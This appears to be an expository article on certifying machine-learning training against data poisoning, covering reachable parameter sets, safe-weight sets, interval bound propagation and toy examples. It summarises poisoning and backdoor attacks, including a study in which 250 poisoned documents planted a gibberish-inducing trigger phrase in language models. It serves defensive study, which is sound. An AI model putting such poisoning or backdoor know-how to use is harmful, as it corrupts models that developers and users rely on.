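# Reachable parameter sets under data poisoning and safe-weight sets of trained models

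## Training as a function of its data, and how poisoning changes the input

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The adversary alters, adds or removes some of the examples so that a model trained on the resulting data misbehaves in a way that suits the adversary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the first known case was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Most defences counter particular known attacks, and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an arms race in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They are among a smaller group of researchers who instead look for certificates, which are proofs that the trained model keeps a stated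 property whatever an adversary does within a stated budget.

Two kinds of certificate concern a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One encloses the reachable parameter set, which contains every setting of the parameters that training could produce under the adversary's interference. The other marks out a safe-weight set, a region around a trained model's parameters in which the model still behaves acceptably. Treating training as a function that takes a dataset and returns parameters helps show how the two relate.

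### From examples to parameters

A model computes an output f(x, θ) from an input x, such as an image, and a parameter vector θ, which in a neural network holds all the weights. The training dataset D consists of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the label, or desired output, for input xᵢ. A loss function L measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training searches for a θ that makes the average loss over D small.

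The usual search method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It goes through the data in small groups, or batches. For each example in a batch B it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change. It then averages these gradients and steps the opposite way:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ, θₜ₋₁), yᵢ), summing over the examples i in B.

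The learning rate α sets the length of the step.

A simple example is the one-parameter model f(x, θ) = θx with squared loss (θx − y)², whose gradient is 2x(θx − y). Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate α = 0.1 and a batch of two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their gradients are −2 and −8, which average −5, so the step moves θ to 0.5. If an adversary changes the second label from 2 to 0, that example's gradient becomes 0, the average becomes −1, and the step moves θ to 0.1. If the next batch is one clean example, (1, 1), the unpoisoned run moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and the poisoned run from 0.1 to 0.28. The steps differ because the gradient depends on the current value of θ. Here the clean example narrows the gap between the runs, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network.

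### The training map

When the initial parameters, the order of the data and the hyperparameters (such as α, the batch size and the number of steps) are fixed, training is a map M from a dataset D to a parameter vector, θ = M(D). Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) assume these three conditions for their certificates in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They note that the conditions could be relaxed, but this would require more computation and give looser guarantees.

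Real training is a function in this sense only if it is engineered to be, and setting a random seed is not enough, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last bits from a + (b + c), and different chips add long sums in different orders. Different hardware also generates different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data loaders reorder the batches when the number of processors changes. Tiny differences can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), showed that flipping one bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

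Engineers can remove these sources of variation. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware and get the same bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training stack of the model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. M is therefore an exact function for at least some large training runs, but an idealisation for most others. Even where M is exact, a guarantee about it covers only one seed and one data order, so a developer who retrains with a new seed has a new M and needs a new certificate. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own guarantee in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026).

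### What the adversary may change

A perturbation model T(D) is the set of all datasets that the adversary could make out of D. It comes in two main forms.

In the bounded form the adversary picks up to n examples and changes each of them a little. For every altered example,

‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε and ‖ỹᵢ − yᵢ‖ ≤ ν,

where the tilde marks the poisoned version and the bars measure distance. Researchers often measure the distance between inputs by the largest change to any one feature, so that ε = 0.01 means that no pixel moves by more than 0.01. For class labels, ν = 1 lets the adversary swap the label for any other. Setting ν = 0 gives clean-label attacks, in which the adversary touches only the inputs, and ε = 0 gives label-flipping. The clean-label case is realistic wherever someone else does the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit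 files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures decide what label they get.

In the unbounded form, the adversary may arbitrarily add, remove or replace up to n examples. Sosnin and colleagues allowed additions and removals in 2024, while their 2025 framework treats removal and one-for-one replacement as separate cases. Some cap is necessary because, unlike a small change, a sufficiently extreme example can produce a gradient of any size and so push the parameters any distance in one step. The 2025 framework clips each entry of each example's gradient to a fixed range, which alters the training procedure. In their 2026 work, Sosnin and colleagues instead require the injected examples to lie in a bounded domain, which can be the whole input space where inputs have natural limits.

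All three papers assume an adversary who knows the data, the architecture, the initial parameters, and the order of the batches. Few real attackers know this much, but a certificate is still valid against them. Knowledge only helps an adversary choose a more damaging dataset from T(D), and the guarantee holds for every dataset in T(D).

Checking the datasets one by one is infeasible. There are about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 10 examples out of 60,000, without counting the possible changes to those examples, and each choice would require its own training run.

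The 2025 analysis counts the budget n per batch, while the 2026 formulation counts it per dataset, so their results are easy to misread. In the 2025 analysis, the adversary can alter up to n examples in every batch. With 50 batches in a single pass over the data and n = 10, a certificate covers up to 500 altered examples, provided that no batch contains more than 10 of them. If the adversary can place the changes anywhere, the same certificate covers only 10 in the whole dataset, since all of them might land in one batch.

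A percentage can understate a poisoning budget, because a tiny share of a large dataset can still contain enough examples for an attack to work. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to each training set. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. At 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An adversary may well be able to reach such numbers. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier work in which buying expired web domains would have given control of 0.01%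 of an image dataset like LAION-400M, or about 40,000 examples, though text and images differ enough to make the comparison loose.

In follow-up runs on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them were packed into each batch. Putting every change in a single batch, the extreme case under a per-dataset reading, may therefore be a poor attack in practice, but a certificate for that reading must still cover it.

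### What the adversary wants

The attack objective J(θ) measures the attack's success on the final model. The adversary looks for the dataset D̃ in T(D) that maximizes J(M(D̃)), and a certificate gives an upper bound on that maximum. Sosnin and colleagues define J for three goals in the 2024 paper, each over k inputs of interest.

An untargeted attack aims to ruin the model in general. Its objective is the average loss,

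J(θ) = (1/k) · Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ).

A targeted attack aims at wrong outputs on chosen inputs. Let A(xᵢ, yᵢ) be the set of acceptable outputs for input i. In the simplest case it contains only the correct one, but it can be wider: for a self-driving car it is safe to mistake a lane marking for a person, though not a person for a lane marking. The objective is the share of inputs with an unacceptable output,

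J(θ) = (1/k) · (number of i for which f(xᵢ, θ) is not in A(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

A backdoor attack adds a second intervention. The adversary plants a hidden association during training and later puts a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, into the test input. Write Z(xᵢ) for the set of all versions of xᵢ that the adversary could present. Then

J(θ) = (1/k) · (number of i for which some x* in Z(xᵢ) gives an f(x*, θ) outside A(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

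The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classifies untargeted attacks as availability attacks and the other two types as integrity attacks, terms borrowed from computer security. Vassilev and colleagues note that a developer can usually detect an availability attack by monitoring ordinary accuracy, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor wants accuracy to stay normal. The objectives above do not include stealth. A certificate that ignores stealth still holds, because requiring the adversary to stay hidden only reduces its options, so an upper bound on what an adversary can do without that requirement also applies with it.

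### Poisoning and adversarial examples

In the better-known adversarial example attack, also called evasion, the adversary makes a small change to a test input x after training, often one that people cannot see, so that the model misclassifies it. The weights θ stay fixed. Targeted poisoning leaves the test input unchanged and instead changes the training data from D to D̃, which changes the weights because θ = M(D̃). A backdoor attack changes both D and x, and Vassilev and colleagues identify it as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data.

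A proof that a trained model withstands all small changes to an input applies to only one θ. Training on poisoned data produces a different θ, which the proof does not cover. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues explain that existing tools for evasion do not carry over directly to poisoning because a poisoning certificate must account for the whole course of training.

A data poisoner can change the weights only by changing the training data, so every parameter vector they can reach is the output of M on some dataset in T(D). This restriction makes a useful bound conceivable. It does not apply to what the NIST taxonomy calls model poisoning, where the attacker controls the parameters and can set them directly.

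### Sound and complete, outside and inside

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A method that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, so in practice it matters how often a sound method returns "unknown".

Most sound methods replace a complicated shape with a simpler one. For an island with a ragged coast, a rectangle drawn around the whole island is an outer approximation, which contains all of the land and some water. A rectangle drawn entirely on land is an inner approximation, which contains no water but misses some of the land. A navigator who wants to know whether the island extends into a shipping lane should use the outer rectangle. If the rectangle stays clear of the lane, so does the island. If it overlaps the lane, the navigator cannot tell whether the overlap contains any land. *UR4NNV* (2024)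 calls this the "Unknown dilemma". A helicopter pilot who needs to be certain of landing on land should use the inner rectangle, because a point in the outer one may be water.

The same rule applies to parameters. A set of possible outcomes, such as the reachable parameters, needs an outer approximation, while a set of permitted values, such as the safe weights, needs an inner one. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) applies this reasoning to sets of good inputs, where an outer approximation would include bad ones. Approximating either kind of set with a simple shape loses completeness but preserves soundness.

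Terminology in this literature varies somewhat. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and use "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. The "exact certification" in the title of the 2026 paper is sound and complete, so it would count as verification under the 2025 definitions.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest outer approximation replaces each number with a range. If a lies in [1, 2] and b in [3, 5], then a + b lies in [4, 7] and a − b in [−4, −1]. The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest product of endpoints, so [−1, 2] times [3, 5] gives [−5, 10]. The method is sound because the true result always lies in the computed range.

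The ranges can be far too wide, however, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction returns [−1, 1]. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a small network that outputs 0 for every input, yet interval arithmetic on the input range [0, 1] shows only that the output lies in [−1, 1]. The same problem can arise at every training step, since the SGD update subtracts from θ a gradient that depends on θ.

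## The two sets, and the inclusion a poisoning guarantee needs

The property P that a poisoning certificate guarantees can be any condition that a parameter vector either meets or fails, such as giving the right class on a list of test images. In their 2025 framework, Sosnin and colleagues require P(M(D̃)) to hold for every dataset D̃ in T(D). Because the adversary chooses among datasets while P is a condition on parameters, it helps to translate the adversary's choices into parameters.

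### Reachable and safe parameters

The reachable parameter set contains everything that training could return:

R = {M(D̃) : D̃ in T(D)}.

The maximal safe-weight set contains everything that would be acceptable, whether or not training could ever return it:

H = {θ : P(θ)}.

The letter H follows *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), which defines such a set. In that paper, P is the condition that the network sends every input in a given region to an output in a given safe region. For an image classifier, the input region might hold all slightly altered versions of one picture, and the safe region all outputs that name the right class.

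In these terms the guarantee is an inclusion:

R ⊆ H.

No successful attack exists exactly when R lies inside H. If R lies inside H, any dataset the adversary picks produces a parameter vector in R, and therefore in H, so P holds. If R does not lie inside H, some θ in R is outside H. By the definition of R, some dataset in T(D) produces that θ, and that dataset is a successful attack.

The inclusion restates the guarantee, but it is useful because the two sets depend on different things. R depends on the training data, the whole training procedure (architecture, loss, learning rate, number of steps), the seed that fixes the initial parameters and the data order, and the adversary's budget. H depends on the architecture, the property and the test inputs. A developer who retrains with a new seed gets a new R but keeps the same H. Adding a picture that the model must classify correctly can shrink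 H and doesn't affect R. H is only as trustworthy as the test examples that define it, so an adversary who can also corrupt the test labels can make H meaningless.

One common choice of P does depend on the training data. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) call a test input x robust if every model trained on a dataset in T(D) gives x the same class as M(D) does. The matching H contains the models that agree with M(D) on x, so it depends on D only through the class M(D) predicts for x.

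### An example with ten labels

Both sets are easy to write down for a very small training problem. The dataset has no inputs, only ten labels, of which seven are 1 and three are 0. The model has one parameter θ, which is its estimate of a typical label. The loss on a label y is (θ − y)²/2, with gradient θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps of size 0.5, each using all ten labels.

If m is the share of 1s, the average gradient is θ − m, and a step is

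θ ← θ − 0.5(θ − m) = 0.5θ + 0.5m.

Each step therefore moves θ halfway towards m. Starting from 0, θ reaches 0.5m after one step and 0.75m after two, so the training map is M(D) = 0.75m. The clean data have m = 0.7 and give θ = 0.525. Let P be the condition θ ≥ 0.42, perhaps because some later decision depends on whether the estimate reaches that level, so H is the half-line from 0.42 upwards.

Suppose the adversary can flip labels, with the budget n counted over the whole dataset. One flip changes m to 0.6 or 0.8, so

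R = {0.45, 0.525, 0.60}.

All three values are at least 0.42, so the training procedure is robust to one flip. With up to two flips,

R = {0.375, 0.45, 0.525, 0.60, 0.675}.

The adversary succeeds by changing two 1s to 0s, which lowers θ to 0.375. The clean model and H are the same in both cases; only the budget, and therefore R, differs.

R can be far smaller than T(D). A budget of two allows 56 datasets, but they lead to only five parameter values. An adversary who turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1 gets the clean model back.

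### Why safe weights cannot decide robustness alone

A poisoner can do harm only by moving a model's weights, and moving them within a certified region does no harm. But even a large region does not by itself protect against poisoning, because its definition doesn't limit how far poisoned data will move the weights.

For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns 0.525 gives the same θ on the clean data as the ten-label gradient-descent procedure. The model and the property are also the same, so H is the same, and so is any smaller safe region computed within it. But with a budget of two flips, gradient descent can reach 0.375, while the constant algorithm has R = {0.525}, so only the constant algorithm is robust. A method that uses only θ and its safe weights must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong, or at least uninformative, about one of them.

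The argument extends to almost any model. Suppose that θ satisfies P, that some other vector θ′ violates it, and that T(D) contains at least one dataset D̃ besides D. Then one training map returns θ on D and θ′ on D̃, and another returns θ on both. A sound method that isn't given the training map therefore can't certify robustness and must return "unknown" for every such θ, even if it is given the data and the budget. The only exception is the trivial case in which every parameter vector satisfies P. The finished model can still be enough to refute robustness. Since T(D) includes the unaltered dataset D, R is not contained in H if M(D) lies outside H.

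The same thing happens between two ordinary runs of gradient descent, so the size of the safe region is an unreliable guide even among realistic procedures, which do use their data. If the ten-label training starts at 0.35 instead of 0 and takes one step instead of two, the clean result is still 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.525. Each flipped label now moves θ by 0.05, compared with 0.075 in the original procedure. The table shows the lowest value in R for all three algorithms. Values in P must be at least 0.42.

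| Flips allowed in the dataset | Start at 0, two steps | Start at 0.35, one step | Ignores the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

With two flips, the original procedure fails and the shorter one passes. The clean parameter is 0.105 above the edge of H in both cases. Turning that margin into a guarantee requires knowing that each flip moves the parameter toward the edge by 0.075 under the original procedure and 0.05 under the shorter one. These numbers come from an analysis of training and amount to a bound on R.

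With many parameters, the direction of movement matters as well. A safe region may have an enormous volume and still be narrow in the direction in which poisoned gradients push. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for regions that leave a model room to learn new tasks, and they similarly warn that a region may be large only in directions that do not help with those tasks.

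Learning theory builds the same point into its definitions. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define poisoning risk for a learner (the algorithm) rather than a hypothesis (the model it returns), because a learner will usually return a different hypothesis once the data have changed.

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training examples' influence from a model, for instance at a user's request. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different batches can produce nearly identical average gradients. A developer can therefore find a dataset without the user's examples that leads to practically the same parameters as the dataset with them. (Similarly, in the ten-label example, all 120 ways to place three 0s among the labels give 0.525.)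 The same weights would then count both as having learned from the examples and as never having seen them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of an algorithm. Robustness to poisoning likewise can't be determined from the weights alone, because it concerns what would have happened with other data.

A safe-weight set can lead to a guarantee for a Bayesian neural network, where training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single vector. Wicker and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing a safe network from this distribution equals the probability that the distribution assigns to the safe-weight set H. The set leads to this guarantee only because the distribution adds information about which weights occur. The guarantee doesn't limit what a poisoner can do, because training on a poisoned dataset would produce a different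 distribution.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe their guarantee for model updates as independent of the data and the algorithm. The guarantee holds only if the developer confines the update to the certified region, for example by projecting the proposed parameters back into it. The projection is then part of the training map, so R lies inside H.

### Approximating each set from the right side

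For a neural network of any size, neither R nor H has a description that a computer can work out exactly in reasonable time. The usual substitutes are an outer bound V, which contains R and possibly more, and a certified safe-weight set Ĥ, which is contained in H and possibly misses some of it. If V lies inside Ĥ, then

R ⊆ V ⊆ Ĥ ⊆ H,

and the guarantee follows. The left-hand inclusion comes from the soundness of the method that computed V, and the right-hand one from the soundness of the method that computed Ĥ. Only the middle one needs checking. If both sets are boxes, which give each parameter a lower and an upper limit, the check is two comparisons per parameter.

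A separate Ĥ is optional. In the 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues compute a box V and then bound the network's outputs over all parameters in V. If the right class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score, all of V is safe, and V itself serves as Ĥ. A separately computed Ĥ is more useful when a developer wants to compare the same safe region with several outer bounds, such as those for different budgets.

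The argument fails if either approximation goes in the wrong direction. A tester might replace V with an inner approximation of R, such as the results of some poisoned training runs. In the ten-label example with two flips, a tester who only tries turning 0s into 1s gets 0.525, 0.60 and 0.675. All three are safe, so the tester wrongly concludes that the procedure is robust, having missed 0.375, which violates P. Even a large number of failed attacks doesn't rule out a successful dataset that nobody tried. Using an outer approximation of H also fails. The half-line from 0.35 upwards contains all of H and every value that two flips can reach, including the unsafe value 0.375.

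The reversed approximations are suited to proving that an attack exists. One poisoned run that ends outside H is enough, or outside a set known to contain H if H is not known exactly. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) get both kinds of proof from a single optimisation problem, where a solver searches for the most damaging dataset. Any dataset it finds is a real attack, and any upper limit it proves on the damage is a certificate.

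The check V ⊆ Ĥ can fail because there is an attack, because V includes parameters that no allowed dataset produces, or because Ĥ leaves out parameters that are safe. The ten-label procedure is robust to one flip, but interval arithmetic carried through its two steps gives V = [0.40, 0.65], which crosses the limit of 0.42, so the check fails although R is safe. Ĥ can also be too small to help against poisoning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that a region containing only the current parameters is a valid safe region if those parameters are safe. V fits inside that region only if no allowed change to the data affects the weights.

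### Bounding the adversary's success

The inclusion either holds or fails, whereas the attack objective J takes numerical values. If P is the condition that J(θ) is at most some limit b, then H is the set of all parameters that meet this limit, and V lies inside H exactly when the largest value of J on V is at most b.

The result that makes outer bounds useful is an inequality that Sosnin and colleagues state in both the 2024 and the 2025 papers. For any V that contains R,

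max over D̃ in T(D) of J(M(D̃)) ≤ max over θ in V of J(θ).

The left side is the best the adversary can do by choosing data, and the right side is the best an imaginary adversary could do by choosing parameters directly from V.

To prove the inequality, let D* be a dataset that attains the maximum on the left, and let θ* = M(D*). Since D* is in T(D), θ* is in R, and so it is in V. The maximum on the right is taken over V, so it is at least J(θ*), which is the left-hand side. If T(D) is infinite, there may be no dataset that attains the maximum. The same reasoning then applies to each dataset separately, with the least upper bound in place of the maximum.

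The proof does not depend on what J measures or how M works. The inequality therefore covers untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks, and it holds even if the training procedure does not use gradients. The difficulty lies in finding a V small enough to be useful and in maximising J over it.

The two sides are equal if V = R. Otherwise the right side may be larger, as the ten-label example shows. Let J(θ) = 0.42 − θ, which is positive when the model fails. With one flip allowed, the true maximum is 0.42 − 0.45 = −0.03, so the adversary cannot make the model fail. Over V = [0.40, 0.65] the maximum is 0.02. An analyst who has only V can conclude that θ will never be more than 0.02 below the limit of 0.42, but cannot rule out failure.

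Even the smallest box around R can be too big, because a box treats the parameters as independent. Suppose the model has two parameters, each trained as above on its own ten labels with seven 1s, and the adversary can flip one of the twenty labels. The adversary can lower either parameter from 0.525 to 0.45, but not both. The smallest box that contains R lets each parameter range from 0.45 to 0.60, so it includes the unreachable pair (0.45, 0.45). If P requires the two parameters to add up to at least 0.95, every reachable pair passes, since the lowest reachable sum is 0.975, but (0.45, 0.45) adds up to only 0.90 and fails. Sosnin and colleagues list this among the limitations of their 2024 method, which assumes the worst poisoning for every parameter at once, something no real attack can achieve. In a network with thousands of parameters, nearly all of a box may consist of unreachable combinations.

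The bound is looser still when J is an average over many test inputs, because the 2024 method finds the worst parameters for each input separately and then averages the results. The parameters that are worst for one input may be harmless for another, and the adversary can produce only one model. This problem doesn't arise with a single test input. Suppose that the ten-label model answers question A correctly if θ ≥ 0.42 and question B correctly if θ ≤ 0.65. With two flips the adversary can reach 0.375, where the model gets A wrong, or 0.675, where it gets B wrong. No θ makes it get both wrong, so the worst possible accuracy is 50%, but treating the questions separately gives a certified accuracy of 0%, even if V is exactly R.

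Finally, maximising J over V is hard when the model is a neural network, so analysts use an upper bound on the maximum instead. Each of these steps can only raise the right-hand side. A low computed bound therefore proves that attacks are weak, but a high one may result from either a dangerous attack or a crude calculation.

### When the data in hand may already be poisoned

Everything above assumes that D is clean and that the adversary acts afterwards. But developers often hold a dataset D that someone may already have altered, and the clean dataset D₀ is lost or was never available. They know only that D is in T(D₀).

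If the perturbation model is symmetric, a certificate computed from D also covers D₀. Symmetric means that whenever the adversary could turn a dataset A into B, it could also turn B into A. D₀ is then in T(D), so the reachable set computed around D includes M(D₀), the model the developer would have trained if nobody had interfered. Drews and colleagues define their perturbation set backward from the observed dataset, as the datasets an attacker could have altered to produce it.

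Such a certificate is useful for an input x whose right answer nobody knows yet. If trusted test examples with known answers exist, the developer can test the model in hand on them directly, since its parameters are known. For x, let P be agreement with the model in hand on x. If R lies inside H, the clean model would have given x the same class, so poisoning within the stated budget did not change the prediction.

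Suppose the ten labels, with their seven 1s, are the observed data and someone may have flipped one of them. The clean data then had six, seven or eight 1s, and the clean estimate would have been 0.45, 0.525 or 0.60. All three are above 0.42, so the possible flip could not have changed whether the estimate reaches 0.42. If someone may have flipped two labels, the clean data might have had only five 1s. The clean estimate would then have been 0.375, which is below 0.42, so the developer can no longer rule out that poisoning changed the answer.

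A prediction can agree with the clean model and still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learner that labels every input negative, whatever its training data. Its predictions are certifiably stable under any poisoning budget, but they are correct only for negative inputs. Balcan and colleagues certify correctness instead. Their learner sees only the corrupted data and attaches a level η to each prediction. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the adversary altered at most a fraction η of the examples and the true labelling rule belongs to a class chosen in advance. The guarantee of correctness depends on this assumption about the labelling rule, which a stability certificate does not need.

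Not every perturbation model is symmetric. An adversary can undo a label flip with another flip, and a small bounded change with an equally small change back. Replacing examples is also symmetric if any restriction on the new examples admits the old ones. The 2026 method of Sosnin and colleagues restricts injected examples to a bounded domain. If that domain does not contain the clean examples the adversary removed, then T(D) does not contain D₀.

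Gao and colleagues also consider adversaries who can only add examples or only remove them. These perturbations are not symmetric, so the certificate has to reverse the perturbation. If the adversary could add examples, the certificate has to cover datasets with examples removed. Drews and colleagues give the case of a developer who suspects that an attacker contributed ten training examples but doesn't know which. The set to check consists of the dataset itself and every version of it with ten examples missing.

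Using the forward direction can give false reassurance. Suppose an adversary can turn up to two 1s into 0s but not the reverse, and the developer wants to know whether the clean estimate was at most 0.65. If the developer works forward from the seven observed 1s, the estimate can only fall, to 0.45 or 0.375, so it appears to stay within the limit. If the developer works backward, the clean data may have had nine 1s, which would put the clean estimate at 0.675, above the limit.

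In their 2026 paper, Sosnin and colleagues assume that each poisoned example occupies the same position in the batches as the clean example it replaced. Their certificate therefore covers the clean model that training would have produced with that order. Gao and colleagues let the adversary shuffle the dataset as well as replace examples, and a certificate for a fixed order does not cover shuffling.

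### Comparing two poisoned models

We may need to compare two poisoned models, for example when two teams train on separately poisoned copies of the same dataset. If the clean dataset D₀ is known, one certificate with budget n covers both models, because both poisoned datasets are in T(D₀) and so both models are in the reachable set around D₀.

The certificate needs a larger budget when it starts from a dataset that is itself poisoned. Each of the two datasets may differ from D₀ in a different set of n examples, so they may differ from each other in up to 2n. A team that has only its own copy therefore needs a budget of 2n to guarantee that the certificate includes the other team's model. If each change to an example is bounded by ε, the certificate must also allow changes of up to 2ε, since the two adversaries may have moved the same example in opposite directions.

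In the ten-label example, suppose that the clean data have six 1s, one team's copy has seven and the other's has five. Each copy is one flip away from the clean data. A one-flip certificate around the copy with seven 1s correctly covers the clean model, at 0.45, but not the other team's model, at 0.375, which fails. A two-flip analysis would include that model, and so would correctly give no certificate.

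The distance between datasets has to be measured in the same units as the budget. *Run-Off Election* (2023) defines this distance as the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one dataset into the other, so replacing one example counts as two changes. Gao and colleagues count a replacement as one change. A budget of ten therefore allows five replacements under the first convention and ten under the second.

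Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, run into the same limit in a problem with no adversary. To bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, they use reachable parameter sets to certify how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced. This certificate holds only at the observed dataset, but the bound concerns the average over all datasets that the same source might have produced. They therefore also certify against k simultaneous replacements, for increasing k, and give datasets less weight the further they are from the observed one. A dataset that differs from the observed one in k examples can differ in k + 1 after one more replacement, so the reachable set has to allow for k + 1 changes.

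## Certifying the weights around a trained model

Most methods for computing a certified safe-weight set Ĥ come from research on weights that vary for reasons other than data poisoning. Training may return a probability distribution over weights, a chip may store a weight incorrectly, or an engineer may round the weights to save memory. All these methods start from a trained model and bound how far its weights can move before it becomes unsafe.

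### Safe boxes for Bayesian networks

In 2020 Wicker and colleagues needed Ĥ to bound the probability that a network drawn at random from a Bayesian neural network's trained distribution gives a safe output for every input in a given region. This probability is the mass that the distribution assigns to H, so the mass of any certified part of H is a lower bound on it.

H may consist of several separate pieces, so the method builds Ĥ as a union of boxes. It draws a weight vector from the distribution and puts a box around it, with a margin for each weight proportional to that weight's variance. It then computes bounds on the network's outputs over all weights in the box and all inputs in the region. If every output within these bounds is safe, the method adds the box to Ĥ. Otherwise it discards the box, even though the box may be safe. After thousands of draws, it merges overlapping boxes to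 avoid counting any probability mass twice, then adds up the mass in the merged boxes.

In the experiments the distribution is a Gaussian with independent weights. If weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, a box with lower limits lⱼ and upper limits uⱼ has mass

∏ⱼ [Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The product has one factor per weight, so a box has to be wide to hold much mass. With 7,000 weights, a single box holds 97% of the mass only if it reaches about 4.6 standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight. But the wider the box, the more likely it is to fail the safety check.

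### Letting weights and inputs vary together

The check extends interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic to a network layer by layer. Ordinary IBP multiplies a range of inputs by fixed weights, but the check also treats the weights as ranges, so bounding each term requires all four products of the endpoints.

If a neuron has inputs z₁ in [1, 2] and z₂ in [3, 4], and weights w₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and w₂ in [−0.1, 0.1], then w₁z₁ lies in [0.9, 2.2]. The four corner products for w₂z₂ are −0.3, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, so it lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. With a bias of −1, the sum lies in [−0.5, 1.6]. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, the output lies in [0, 1.6]. With the weights fixed at 1 and 0, it would lie in [0, 1]. The next layer multiplies the wider range by its own uncertain weights, so the ranges can grow quickly with depth.

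The linear variant carries straight-line bounds instead of plain numbers. If w is at least w_L and z is at least z_L, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

wz ≥ w_L·z + z_L·w − w_L·z_L.

The right-hand side contains no product of two unknowns. A similar inequality using the upper limit on w bounds wz from above. Because w and z remain variables in these expressions, terms that depend on the same quantity can partly cancel in later layers, which plain intervals do not allow. However, computation time grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

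Wicker and colleagues compared the two variants on an aircraft collision avoidance task, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. One property required the network to advise a descent throughout a set of encounters, and another required a climb. With IBP, they proved that at least 97.4% of the probability mass satisfied the descent property and at least 97.0% satisfied the climb property, in about two minutes each. The linear variant raised these lower bounds to 98.0% and 98.7% but took ten to twelve minutes.

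They also tested MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, IBP certified a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With 512 neurons per layer (close to a million parameters), the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, the certificates for these two-layer networks covered input changes of only 0.001 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

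### Unsafe weights and average predictions

A low lower limit could result from a bad network or a loose calculation, and the limit alone cannot show which. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the maximal unsafe set K, which is everything outside H. K contains every weight vector that gives an unsafe output for at least one input in the region. If the method certifies that some boxes lie inside K, then 1 minus their mass is an upper limit on the probability of drawing a safe network.

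Unsafe boxes also have a use against poisoning, because a poisoned training run that ends inside one is a proven attack.

The 2023 paper also certifies the decision of the whole Bayesian network, which averages the predictions of all networks in the distribution. The method bounds the prediction over each box, whether or not the box is safe, weights that bound by the box's mass, and assumes the worst possible prediction for all mass outside the boxes.

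In the largest experiment, Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of another collision avoidance system into 1.8 million regions. They report that 74.0% were certifiably safe, meaning that the probability of a safe network exceeded 0.98. Another 20.6% were certifiably unsafe, with a probability below 0.05, and most of the rest fell in between.

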